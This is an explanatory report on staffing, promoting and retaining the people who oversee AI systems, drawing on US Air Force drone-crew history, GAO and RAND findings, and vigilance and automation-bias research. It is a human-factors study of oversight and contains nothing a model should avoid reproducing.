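# Recruiting, promoting and keeping the people who oversee AI systems, with military drone crews as the main precedent

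## What AI overseers do, and why drone crews are a useful comparison

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system, check what it produces and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the law classes as high-risk, and companies rely on it well outside those categories. One example is AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps with little direction. In a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 agents in use, 74% depended mainly on people to judge the results, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

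An overseer is anyone whose job is to monitor an AI system or review its output, and who has some power to correct or stop it. An organization that depends on overseers has to recruit them, offer them some prospect of promotion and persuade them to stay. It also has to guard against box-checking, which means completing the recorded steps of a review without exercising the judgment it requires. The US Air Force has had a similar staffing problem since the mid-2000s with the crews who fly its armed drones from bases in the United States, and public sources document that problem at length.

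### An overseer's shift

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that run driverless vehicles to ask about their remote assistants, the people who help a vehicle from a distance when it meets something confusing. The companies' replies describe an overseer's working day in some detail.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, has assistants who advise the trucks but do not drive them. When a truck meets a problem such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request, and an assistant looks at the scene and offers information or advice. The truck's software acts on the response only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to pull off the road by itself. The assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between four days on with three off and three days on with four off. Aurora restricts conversation and personal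 phones in the room, tells assistants to leave the workstation during breaks, and records every session under the assistant's user ID. May Mobility, a robotaxi company, begins each shift with a questionnaire that asks whether the assistant is rested and sober, and a site manager then decides whether that person is fit to work.

Waymo, the largest of these operations to publish a headcount, had about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for 3,000 vehicles, or one for roughly every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026); the other assistants only give advice. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office replied that a National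 Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this. If the vehicles do sometimes follow dangerous advice, the assistants carry more responsibility than the word "advice" suggests.

Other overseers work on finished output, and a hospital is a better example of their work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and illustrate it with a tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist compares each mark with the image and overrides the wrong ones. A senior radiologist audits decisions afterwards. A clinical safety officer checks many cases for signs that the tool's accuracy is drifting, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected patients and report the fault to the vendor. These four people divide up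 the watching, sampling, reviewing, escalating and stopping, and the one who can stop the tool ranks some way above the person most likely to see the fault first.

This report refers throughout to three kinds of overseer. Live monitors watch a system as it runs and have seconds or minutes to act. Reviewers read a finished decision, document or piece of code and approve, correct or reject it, usually from a queue. Evaluators test a model for dangerous or unreliable behavior before and after its release, and somebody else decides what to do about their findings. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that most writers use "human oversight" only for work on a running system, which would exclude evaluators. This report includes them because organizations have the same trouble hiring, listening to and keeping them as they do with the other two kinds.

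The quality of an AI system is a poor guide to how many overseers an organization needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### The drone crew

The Air Force calls its drones remotely piloted aircraft, or RPAs. The two relevant here are the MQ-1 Predator, which it retired in 2018, and the MQ-9 Reaper. A Reaper crew consists of a pilot, usually an officer, and an enlisted sensor operator, who controls the cameras and other sensors. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that a crew overseas handles take-off and landing, and a crew in the continental United States flies the rest of the mission over electronic links. The US-based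 crews work from bases such as Creech in Nevada and Cannon in New Mexico.

The Air Force measures demand for drones in combat lines. One combat line is the capacity to keep a drone over a region almost continuously, and the number of lines rose from 33 in 2008 to 60 in 2015. To provide this coverage, crews work in shifts around the clock and go home after each one. The Defense Department's ordinary rules on rest between deployments did not cover people who fought from their home base, so drone units had no protected time away from combat. The Air Force approved a substitute, known as combat-to-dwell, only in January 2017 and planned to complete it in fiscal year 2024.

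Much of a drone crew's work resembles AI oversight. Crews watch for long stretches and occasionally face a very high-stakes decision that affects people far away. They also belong to a new occupation that developed alongside an older, more admired one. The Air Force at first borrowed its drone pilots from manned aircraft, and didn't give them their own career field, 18X, until 2010. AI overseers, too, often have a newer and less admired job than the engineers who build the models or the professionals whose work the models now do.

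But drone crews also like some things about the job. In 12 of GAO's 14 focus groups with pilots and sensor operators, participants agreed that affecting front-line operations every day was a good part of the job. Someone who rejects a faulty insurance letter has less to show for the work, because when that sort of oversight succeeds, nothing happens.

### Where the comparison fails

The plainest difference is that drone crews operate a weapon and see people die. Distress among them may come from killing, and nobody should read it as the ordinary cost of staring at a screen. (Some content moderators, who look at violent material for a living, are closer to drone crews in this respect than robotaxi assistants are.)

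Military drone pilots also cannot quit as easily as civilian reviewers, who can leave within weeks. An 18X pilot owes the Air Force six years after finishing undergraduate drone training, and according to GAO the first group reached the end of that commitment only in fiscal year 2019. Members of that group who were unhappy in the early 2010s could not resign until then. Low attrition among drone pilots in a given year is therefore weak evidence that they were content, though it is stronger evidence for civilian overseers.

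Drone crews also have more direct control than AI overseers. A drone pilot flies the aircraft, and two people attend to one machine, whereas a Waymo assistant advises dozens of cars and steers none of them. More important, a drone crew mostly searches the ground for something, while an AI overseer checks a machine's work for mistakes. The Air Force's experience therefore provides a good deal of evidence about recruitment, promotion, exhaustion and retention, but very little about whether people trust machines too readily, so that question needs other evidence.

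### What watching does to people

People detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth first measured it in the laboratory, in work for the Royal Air Force published in 1948. His subjects watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial and reported when it occasionally made a double step. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% within half an hour, then fell more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the 75 years of research since in *The vigilance decrement*. They note that in Mackworth's experiments a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, reduced or removed the decline, as did telling people how well they were doing, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

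An overseer can miss a signal for more than one reason, and the difference matters for managing overseers. Researchers separate the reasons with signal detection theory, which assumes that each event gives an observer some strength of evidence that it is a real signal. The values for signals and non-signals form two overlapping spreads. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two spreads divided by their standard deviation. The criterion is the strength of evidence at which the observer will report a signal. If d′ falls, the observer becomes worse at telling signals from non-signals. If the criterion rises instead, the observer can still tell them apart as well as before but reports less often, so correct detections and false alarms both fall.

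Klein and Feltmate find the field still divided over which of these happens, and they add that a person on a long watch may stop looking. In one experiment they describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun in 1969 varied the share of trials with a real target from 2% to 36%, and both correct detections and false alarms rose as targets became more common. If the same holds for AI oversight, an overseer whose AI system is nearly always right will hesitate to report a fault, even while looking at it. The stimuli in these studies were flashes, disks and pointers, so the findings apply best to people monitoring a system live and less surely to a reviewer who reads at her own pace.

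Reviewers are more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect. Those participants did worse than the ones without the aid. They missed events that it did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

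Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a version of this with a coding agent. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed the visible checks in another third, and in the rest passed those checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. When they failed to fix it and rated their confidence, they chose four or five out of five 79% of the time. An overseer's confidence in the work is therefore a poor measure of oversight. Keyboard activity is also a poor measure. People who caught the defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, so a manager who rewarded visible busyness would reward the wrong reviewers.

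Burnout takes longer to develop. It consists of exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of achievement after prolonged stress at work. The standard questionnaire, first published by Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson in 1981, asks people how often they have certain feelings about their work and scores each of the three components separately. A "burnout rate" therefore depends on which components a survey counts and where it sets the cut-off, so rates from two surveys may not be comparable. Cynicism is probably the most important component to watch in oversight, because a reviewer who is only tired may still care whether the answer is right.

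*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses "approval fatigue", which sets in faster than burnout. People who face one permission request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper recommends breaks and rotation between tasks, which suit a lapse within a day's work. Whether years of such work cause burnout in AI overseers is a separate question, and drone crews offer longer experience of burnout.

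### Bainbridge's argument

Many of these worries appeared together in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper on chemical plants and cockpits. The paper begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones. The operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

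Operators do both duties badly. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and a feel for the current state of the process, which takes time to build. In plants under manual control, operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to acquire that feel. Yet operators take over when conditions are abnormal and they need more skill than usual. Mackworth's half-hour limit means they can't keep watch for long, so the plant needs alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers traditionally made operators fill in a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

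The company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, but now asks the operator to confirm that its decisions are correct. At best, the operator can judge whether a result looks acceptable. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) concludes from Bainbridge's argument that the company also cannot save money by hiring unskilled watchers, because they would not know what to look for.

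Bainbridge also saw that automation could lower operators' status. The monitoring job left to them is very boring but very responsible, and it gives them no chance to acquire the skill that the responsibility requires. Because a worker's status depends largely on skill, operators reduced to monitoring tended to insist on high pay as the last sign of a status the work no longer justified. At one plant, managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process back to manual. These points rest more on observation and reasoning than on measurement, and they concern factories. They suggest that the quality of oversight is linked to the overseer's status, but that link needs testing.

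### Three explanations of box-checking

A review might turn into a formality because the job has low prestige, meaning poor standing in the eyes of colleagues, superiors and outsiders, as distinct from its pay or formal rank. Low prestige would cause missed errors only indirectly, by leading able people to apply elsewhere and experienced ones to leave, and by making those who remain reluctant to contradict more respected colleagues. The caliber of recruits does seem to matter. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members.

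Workload is a rival explanation. Overseers may have too little time for each decision or too few real faults to find, and then even respected and capable ones would fail. Participants in the same study spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairs after the discovery, so the gap may overstate how much extra time helps. The effect of recent faults is more suggestive. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with Baddeley and Colquhoun's results.

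The remaining answer is that overseers have no authority to act and never learn whether they were right. Gaube and colleagues list authority as a precondition for intervening, and warn that poor arrangements can leave people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. Feedback may matter as much. Participants in the coding study saw the results of their first three tasks before they began the next three, and their success with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain part of that increase, since the study had no group without feedback.

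Ditz and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, power to affect it, control over one's own conduct (which fatigue impairs) and suitable motives. Low prestige would mainly damage overseers' motives and, through its effect on recruitment, their knowledge. Heavy workload reduces their self-control. Lack of authority removes their power to affect the system, and lack of feedback limits their knowledge of it.

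The most informative test would be to plant known errors in the work and then ask overseers, in confidence, what they had noticed. Overseers who saw an error and let it pass lack either the authority or the nerve to act on it. If they never saw it, the likelier causes are workload and poor recruits. Giving the same people fewer cases, or a higher share of faulty ones, can separate the two. If they then catch a much larger share of the errors, the recruits were adequate. Mitchell and colleagues favor planted errors and suggest that a missed one might trigger a break or retraining. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the machine. That objection is much weaker if overseers know that some errors are tests and learn soon afterwards which ones.

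Few organizations publish such tests, so most of the evidence has to come from comparing jobs. The three causes tend to occur together, because an employer who thinks little of a job is likely to give it heavy quotas and no veto as well. Two kinds of case can help separate them. One is a high-prestige occupation whose members check boxes anyway, which would show that low standing is not necessary for box-checking. The other is a job in which the employer changed one condition and left the rest roughly the same. The Air Force raised pay, cut the workload and created a new honor for its drone crews at different times.

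## How drone flying became a career of its own

Before 2010, the Air Force borrowed pilots from fighters, bombers, tankers and cargo planes to fly its drones, usually for three or four years, and the pilots expected to go back afterwards. In fiscal year 2006 they kept 12 combat lines going, and the Pentagon planned to have 21 for the Predator alone by 2010. By 2007 commanders were asking for more than 21.

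GAO's *Air Force* (2014), an audit of how the service managed its drone pilots, lists the stopgaps used to staff drones. The Air Force lengthened drone tours and then extended them indefinitely. It called up pilots from the National Guard and Reserve, and from 2009 it sent some new graduates of ordinary pilot training straight to drones. Some borrowed pilots stayed for more than six years without knowing when they would return to the aircraft they had trained on.

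Squadron commanders chose which of their pilots to send to drones. Headquarters officials and two commanders of manned-aircraft squadrons told GAO that most commanders sent their less skilled pilots and less competent officers. According to an Air Force document, "lower quality pilots are generally sent to RPA squadrons," and the pilots chosen for drones had tended to do worse on flight-safety evaluations than those their commanders kept.

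### The 18X field

In October 2010 General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force's chief of staff, ordered the service to create the 18X field, whose officers would fly only drones. Spinetta (2013) connects the decision to the political scientist Stephen Rosen's theory of military innovation, in which a new way of fighting becomes established once the officers who practice it can rise to senior rank. Schwartz was trying to build a constituency for drones inside the service. Three years later, Spinetta thought the promotion path was faltering.

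An 18X officer trained for about ten months, first learning basic flying in a small manned aircraft, then moving on to simulators and finally to a drone training unit. Air Force officials said the first phase cost about $65,000 per pilot, compared with an average of $557,000 for the corresponding phase of manned-aircraft training.

The new lieutenants in the field needed senior officers to lead and mentor them, so in 2011 the Air Force permanently converted about 475 manned-aircraft pilots, mostly majors and lieutenant colonels, to drone flying.

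The Air Force struggled to recruit drone pilots. It filled only 82% of its drone training places in 2012, while its manned-aircraft courses were full. By January 2013, 12 Air Force Academy cadets had volunteered for 40 drone places, according to Live Science's *US Air Force Facing Drone Pilot Shortage, Study Finds* (2013). Both figures come from a Brookings Institution paper by Colonel Bradley Hoagland, who also found that trainees dropped out of drone flight screening at three times the rate of traditional pilots. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unmanned Unmanned Slots*, he blamed poor selection before the screening. Headquarters officials told GAO that cadets knew little about the work and that some in the service looked down on flying from the ground. Because many missions were secret, the Air Force could do little to advertise them.

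The field grew nonetheless. In December 2013, 249 of the Air Force's 1,366 drone pilots (18%) were dedicated 18X officers. Six years later, 1,127 of 1,768 were (64%), according to GAO's 2020 audit. The number of dedicated pilots rose by 878 while the number of other drone pilots fell by 476, so the new officers both expanded the field and replaced borrowed and converted pilots. The replacement was gradual, and in March 2016 temporary pilots from manned aircraft still filled 37% of drone pilot positions. Headquarters staff told GAO that no other Air Force field relied so heavily on temporary people.

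According to GAO's 2014 and 2020 reports, the Air Force had 1,366 drone pilots in December 2013. It needed about 1,600. GAO's 2019 report on promotion instead gives 1,366 as the number required in fiscal year 2013, and calculates that requirements then grew by 76%, to 2,404 in 2018. Stars and Stripes repeated the claim. Measured from 1,600, requirements grew by about 50%.

### The promotion record

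An Air Force officer's first two promotions are close to automatic. After that, a board of at least five senior officers reads the records of everyone eligible and picks the best qualified. Drone pilots compete in the same category as other pilots and most other officers. Boards generally consider them for promotion to major after about ten years, and the service can force out those not selected, so a low promotion rate puts their jobs at risk.

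GAO examined 24 boards held between 2006 and 2013 that considered officers for promotion to major, lieutenant colonel or colonel. Drone pilots' promotion rates were below the average for all officers in their category on 20 boards, and below the average for manned-aircraft pilots on 21. (A footnote in the 2019 report wrongly gives 20 for the comparison with other pilots.) On nine boards, drone pilots had the lowest rate of any career field. Fewer than ten drone pilots were eligible on eight of the boards, so the individual rates are unreliable, but the overall direction is clear. If drone pilots had been equally likely to fall above or below the average for other pilots on each board, they would have fallen below it on 21 or more of the 24 about once in 7,000 tries.

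The gap then narrowed. These are the boards for which GAO's 2019 report gives full counts:

| Board | Drone pilots | Bomber pilots | Fighter pilots | Mobility (cargo and tanker) pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To major, 2014 | 29 of 31 (94%) | 47 of 50 (94%) | 189 of 201 (94%) | 355 of 388 (91%) |
| To lieutenant colonel, 2017 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 18 of 23 (78%) | 75 of 90 (83%) | 143 of 199 (72%) |
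| To colonel, 2016 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 32 of 51 (63%) | 34 of 65 (52%) |

GAO calls drone pilots' promotion rates for the two lower ranks "generally similar" to those of other pilots from 2013, meaning within ten percentage points on eight boards out of ten. The drone pilots' rate for lieutenant colonel rose from 56% in 2012 to 76% in 2013 and stayed near that level. From 2013 to 2017, it was seven to ten points below the fighter pilots' rate on every board, but on four of the five boards it was higher than the rate for mobility pilots, who fly cargo planes and tankers.

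The 2016 figure for colonel looks much worse, but it is weak evidence of a disadvantage because only five drone pilots were eligible, of whom one was promoted. The boards promoted 79 of the 137 eligible pilots from the other three groups, or 57.7%. If each drone pilot had the same chance, the probability that one or none would be promoted is 0.423⁵ + 5 × 0.577 × 0.423⁴, or about 11%. Two more promotions would have raised the drone pilots' rate to 60%. GAO found a notable gap at this rank across the whole period from 2013 to 2017, which is better evidence than 2016 alone, but fewer than ten drone pilots were eligible in each of those years.

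### Weaker candidates or biased boards?

One explanation for the early promotion gap is that the Air Force assigned weaker officers to drones and promotion boards judged them correctly. The other is that the boards marked officers down for having flown drones.

The Air Force's own documents support the first. Its Personnel Center had also found that two things most improved an officer's chances of promotion in general: an advanced degree, and a military education course taken in person at an Air Force school instead of by correspondence. Drone pilots were less likely to have either.

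But pilots in all ten focus groups that GAO held for the 2014 report said they had limited opportunity for this sort of development, chiefly because their units were too busy. Someone with a missing course might therefore be a mediocre officer or a good one whom the squadron couldn't spare. The Secretary of the Air Force evidently saw the problem, because from 2008 he told every board that drone pilots' records might look different for operational reasons.

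Evidence of bias is thinner. Officials, a unit commander and some pilots described a stigma, but nobody documented a board acting on it.

GAO proposed a way to separate the explanations. The Personnel Center used logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each item in an officer's record changes the odds of promotion when the other items are held constant. A simplified version, with the term GAO wanted added at the end, would be:

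log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁(school in person) + b₂(advanced degree) + b₃(reprimand) + c(drone pilot)

Here p is the officer's chance of promotion. If c were close to zero, the drone pilots' records would account for the gap. If c were clearly negative, drone pilots were promoted less often than other officers with equally good records, which would suggest either bias or weaknesses that don't appear in the records. Because the test holds schooling constant, it can't detect any harm done by a job that kept people out of school. Adding each pilot's flight evaluations from before the transfer would have helped with that.

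The Air Force never ran the analysis. It replied that drone pilots belonged to a larger category of officers it had already studied, so the same factors must apply to them, but this assumed what the analysis was meant to test. Personnel Center officials had also said that they didn't usually study the effect of temporary assignments, which most drone pilots were on. That reason no longer applied by September 2018, when 83% of the pilots were permanent. In June 2018, the officials told GAO that they knew of no plans to do the analysis, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

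Air Force officials credited the improvement mostly to the 18X field and the more competitive officers it attracted. But a lieutenant who joined 18X in 2010 would not normally be considered for promotion to major until about 2020. The new lieutenant colonels of 2013 must have started in other fields, and many were probably among the pilots the Air Force had converted in 2011. So if better candidates closed the gap, they were mostly transfers rather than new recruits.

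The timing of two other remedies doesn't fit the jump in the promotion rate to lieutenant colonel well. In 2012 the Air Force reserved 46 places at its schools for drone pilots, but it gave them to officers competing for promotion to major, so they can't explain the jump. In 2008 the Secretary began instructing promotion boards to make allowances for drone pilots, but the rate for lieutenant colonel was still between 44% and 56% on the four boards from 2009 to 2012, so the instructions seem to have achieved little by themselves.

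The choice of which pilots to send to drones probably explains a good part of the early gap in promotions, though nobody can say how much. Low prestige could still be a cause, because commanders who thought little of drone flying had good reason to assign their weakest pilots to it. Poor promotion results then gave the next group of cadets a reason to stay away.

### Why staff posts matter

A pilot who wants to become a colonel needs experience outside flying, because promotion boards weigh breadth of experience. Staff posts are mostly non-flying jobs, at headquarters and elsewhere, in areas such as policy, accident investigation or advising foreign militaries. The Air Force uses them to prepare officers for senior leadership.

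In fiscal year 2018, 83 Air Force staff posts required a drone pilot and 330 required a fighter pilot. The larger size of the fighter force explains only part of the difference. There were about 3.5 of these posts for every 100 drone pilots the Air Force required, and 8.4 for every 100 fighter pilots it required.

Few organizations had a staff post that called for a drone pilot. The Air Force allotted 99% of the drone-pilot posts that organizations asked for that year, but only 29% of the fighter-pilot posts, because it was short of fighter pilots. In 2013 the service had counted 111 drone staff posts and planned to reach 300 by fiscal year 2023. The later count of 83 was far below that goal, though it may not cover quite the same jobs.

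Officials told GAO that the number was small because the field was new. They also admitted that the Air Force had cut squadrons over the previous decade without properly checking how many staff posts the remaining squadrons needed, which left some fields with too many posts. A 2017 review found 279 aviator posts that had been unfilled for at least four years. Older fields had senior jobs they couldn't fill while the drone field had too few, and the chief of staff urged organizations to convert posts like these to drone-pilot posts.

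Drone pilots also had few chances to command. When GAO reported in 2014, no drone pilot had become a general. A later Air Force improvement program included an initiative to create a drone wing (a unit of several squadrons) led by a drone pilot. The Air Force marked the initiative "complete", but GAO found that the wing did not exist.

Promotion can depend heavily on vacancies, as it did for enlisted sensor operators. In 2017 the Air Force promoted 128 of 370 eligible sensor operators, or 35%, compared with 32% of other enlisted people. Officials explained that enlisted promotions fill openings at the next grade within each occupation, and that the Air Force had 128 such openings to fill that year, so the higher rate is not necessarily a sign of esteem.

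### Enlisted pilots

The Air Force had long insisted that only officers fly its drones, arguing that the aircraft use complex airspace and sometimes fire missiles. In December 2015 it made an exception for the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone, and began training enlisted pilots for it. By March 2018, 11 enlisted pilots were flying operational missions, 30 were in training and the service had selected another 30.

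Opening the job to enlisted people could have lowered its standing, since a commission had been part of what marked a drone pilot as a real pilot. But promotion rates barely changed. Boards promoted 76% of eligible drone pilots to lieutenant colonel in 2015, 78% in 2016 and 75% in 2017. These rates are weak evidence that the job kept its standing, because a dozen or so enlisted pilots on a different aircraft could hardly have changed how boards saw Reaper pilots. They also don't show what other pilots said about the job. GAO assessed the enlisted pilot program as a source of extra pilots and didn't look at prestige.

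### Drone careers in the Army and Marine Corps

The Army and Marine Corps made the opposite choice early on. When GAO compared the services in 2014, both had enlisted people flying their drones and operating the sensors, without separate pilot and sensor operator jobs.

The Army's experience suggests that making drone operation a separate occupation does not ensure that operators get enough training. On paper, the Army had more than enough operators, with over 100% of positions filled from fiscal year 2012 to 2015. But GAO reported in 2017 that 61 of the Army's 73 drone units flew less than half of the Army's yearly minimum of 340 training hours in 2015. An Army review found that its drones had a higher mishap rate than its other aircraft, which officials attributed partly to lack of training.

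Soldiers generally fly small drones, unlike the larger ones, in addition to their normal job. Major Lucas Ziller, an infantry officer, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that this has to stop. He writes that the Army keeps spending more on drones but has barely changed how it manages the people who use them.

Ziller bases his case on a change in the work. He helped bring AI-enabled drones into a battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division during a deployment to the Middle East, where a single processor at one launch site could take in up to twenty sensor feeds. The software detected and tracked objects and ranked them for human attention. Soldiers, who were overseers in this report's terms, checked the important detections, threw out false ones and passed the rest to a commander or a shooter.

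He wants the Army to make this a permanent specialty inside its ground combat branches, as it does with mortar crews, while aviation units keep the larger aircraft. Soldiers would move up from operating drones to leading teams, teaching and developing new equipment. The Army would choose them by aptitude tests and observed performance instead of relying mainly on volunteers or whomever a unit assigns. Choosing them this way would deal with the problem the Air Force created when it let squadron commanders choose.

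The essay is a proposal, not Army policy. It draws on Ziller's deployment and the war in Ukraine, but it doesn't compare units that have specialists with units that don't. The claim that part-timers struggle to keep up with fast-changing software is plausible, but whether a new specialty would fix this depends on training time and senior posts. Neither the Army nor the Air Force automatically supplied these when it created a drone occupation.

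### Job ladders for AI overseers

A company or hospital that staffs AI oversight by borrowing from other teams should expect to get the people those teams can most easily spare. It can avoid this by letting the head of oversight choose, or at least check for it by comparing the past appraisals of those who move with those who stay. Creating a new job title won't help much if the other teams keep sending their weaker people.

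A new oversight team also needs senior people on its first day, before it has had time to train its own. The Air Force dealt with this by permanently moving several hundred experienced officers to drone flying. An AI company could do the same with a few respected engineers, provided the move is permanent enough to give them a stake in the job's reputation.

Employers should then track how many senior posts require experience as an overseer. In the hospital described earlier, a clinical lead can suspend a faulty AI tool. If the hospital reserved that post for someone who had spent years auditing the tool's output, its auditors would have a senior post to work towards, and the person with the power to stop the tool would know how it fails. Employers should also check that overseers who work shifts have time to earn the qualifications required for promotion.

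Most oversight teams will be too small for one year's promotion rate to show whether overseers are at a disadvantage. To find out, an employer will have to pool several years of data and compare overseers with other employees who have similar records, so it will need to collect the data from the start.

Making the career too narrow is risky. An 18X officer is qualified to fly only drones, and the Air Force could offer such a career because it expected to fly them for decades. AI products change much faster, so a career built around one product may not outlast it. Ziller's specialty is a better model in this respect because it covers several roles and doesn't depend on any particular aircraft.

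The promotion figures don't measure how well drone crews did their work. The case for a career ladder is that it affects who applies and who stays, and the later record on this is encouraging. By 2024, Air Force officials were telling GAO that high retention, along with reduced requirements, had given them enough drone crews. The service had also changed pay and working conditions by then, so the separate career field can account for only part of the improvement.

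## Workload and burnout among drone crews

The new career field could not supply drone pilots as fast as commanders wanted them. The Air Force went from 33 combat lines to 65 in six years, reaching 65 in 2014, with only about 80% of its authorized pilot positions filled. It made up the difference by having each crew fly more. Predator and Reaper pilots flew more than 900 hours a year while fighter pilots averaged 250, according to Hardison, Aharoni and colleagues (2017), in *Stress and Dissatisfaction in the Air Force's Remotely Piloted Aircraft Community*. (An appendix to the same study puts the fighter pilots' figure at about 200.)

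The 900 hours a year that each drone pilot flew reflected a staffing decision. Because a drone's cockpit is on the ground, a fresh crew can take over in mid-flight, so the Air Force could in principle have divided the flying among any number of pilots. One continuous line needs a pilot at the controls for 8,760 hours a year, which takes about ten pilots at 900 hours each or 35 at 250 hours. An employer whose AI system needs live monitors around the clock likewise decides how many people share a fixed number of hours.

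Drone pilots typically flew five days a week, compared with perhaps three for other pilots, and had the same additional duties in their squadrons, such as running training or scheduling. Troops who deploy overseas leave much of their routine administrative work behind, but drone crews fought from home and still had to do it.

The Air Force cut the number of lines to 60 in the summer of 2015, mainly to staff its training units and produce more pilots. Even if it had kept every pilot on combat duty and spread the reduction equally among them, a pilot's 900 hours would have fallen only to about 830.

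### What crews told RAND

Hardison and colleagues did their study at RAND, a nonprofit that runs a research center for the Air Force. Air Force Special Operations Command, which flies drones from Cannon, asked for the study in 2014 after GAO had reported discontent among drone pilots. The researchers held 28 focus groups with 186 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff. About half belonged to Special Operations Command and the rest to Air Combat Command, which ran most of the other drone squadrons. The sessions took place before the cut in combat lines, when the crews' workload was close to its peak.

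Each session lasted 90 minutes and began with a written questionnaire on the best and worst things about the job and what the Air Force should change. Participants answered it before any discussion, so the more talkative members of a group could not influence the others' answers. The researchers sorted the answers into 20 themes. After the first round of discussion, participants completed a second questionnaire with about 70 items to rate, including a ten-item measure of burnout.

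These are the shares of participants who raised some of the main themes in writing:

| Theme | Special Operations Command | Air Combat Command |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people for the work | 83% | 76% |
| Location of the base | 69% | 60% |
| Too little time for tasks, too few breaks | 58% | 51% |
| Shift work and scheduling | 55% | 57% |
| Lack of training | 35% | 58% |
| Fatigue, sleep and mental health | 13% | 8% |
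| *Liked:* the mission | 68% | 50% |
| *Liked:* colleagues | 37% | 17% |

Staffing was the most common complaint in both commands, and the mission was what people liked best. Sensor operators rated the statement "I like my job" about 4.5 out of 5 on average. They still cared about the work, which supports the view that workload can wear out an overseer with good motives. Their satisfaction depended on the mission having a purpose, though. One participant, whose unit was still circling Afghanistan as the war there wound down, called the flights a complete waste of time.

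About a third of respondents scored in the burnout range, and slightly more than a third showed no sign of burnout. The study describes a cut-off of 3.5 on a seven-point scale but uses 4 in its results. Many respondents scored between 3 and 4, so the lower cut-off would have produced a higher rate. Respondents also filled in this measure after a long discussion of problems with their jobs, which may have raised their scores.

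The questionnaire gives one overall score, which closely tracks emotional exhaustion. It does not report cynicism separately, so RAND could learn little from it about whether crews had stopped caring if they got things right. The researchers did not test how well anyone flew, but they did ask whether stress at work had interfered with people's ability to do their jobs. In most groups, fewer than one in ten answered "a lot". That is reassuring only if tired people judge their own performance well, and the programmers in the coding experiment described earlier misjudged theirs.

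If long exposure to stress causes burnout, burnout scores should rise with time spent in drone work. They did in Special Operations Command, where the correlation was r = .30, so time in drone work was associated with about 9% (r squared) of the variation in burnout. The correlation was –.07 in Air Combat Command and .11 for everyone together, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero.

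Hardison and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference. The Air Combat Command group included instructors at Holloman, a training base in New Mexico, who had long experience with drones but no longer worked combat shifts. If the break had helped them recover, their answers would hide any link between experience and burnout. The researchers judged their samples too small to test this. Departures could also hide a link, because the surveys miss people who burned out and left. To find out whether the job gradually wears people down, the Air Force would have to follow the same people for several years.

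The participants were volunteers whom supervisors had invited, so one third is not a reliable estimate for the whole force. The finding about staffing is more reliable, because participants in every occupation in both commands made the same complaint.

### Separating exhaustion from the effects of killing

Other surveys of American crews found broadly similar levels of exhaustion. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey of 296 Predator and Reaper operators, in which 14–26% reported high exhaustion and burnout. In another, of 900 operators, 46% reported high stress and 29% reported exhaustion and burnout. A study of more than 800 operators linked fatigue and burnout to having to stay alert to sights and sounds for long periods, as people who monitor AI systems live also have to do.

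These rates apply to most AI overseers only to the extent that the exhaustion comes from long hours and night shifts rather than from killing or watching people die.

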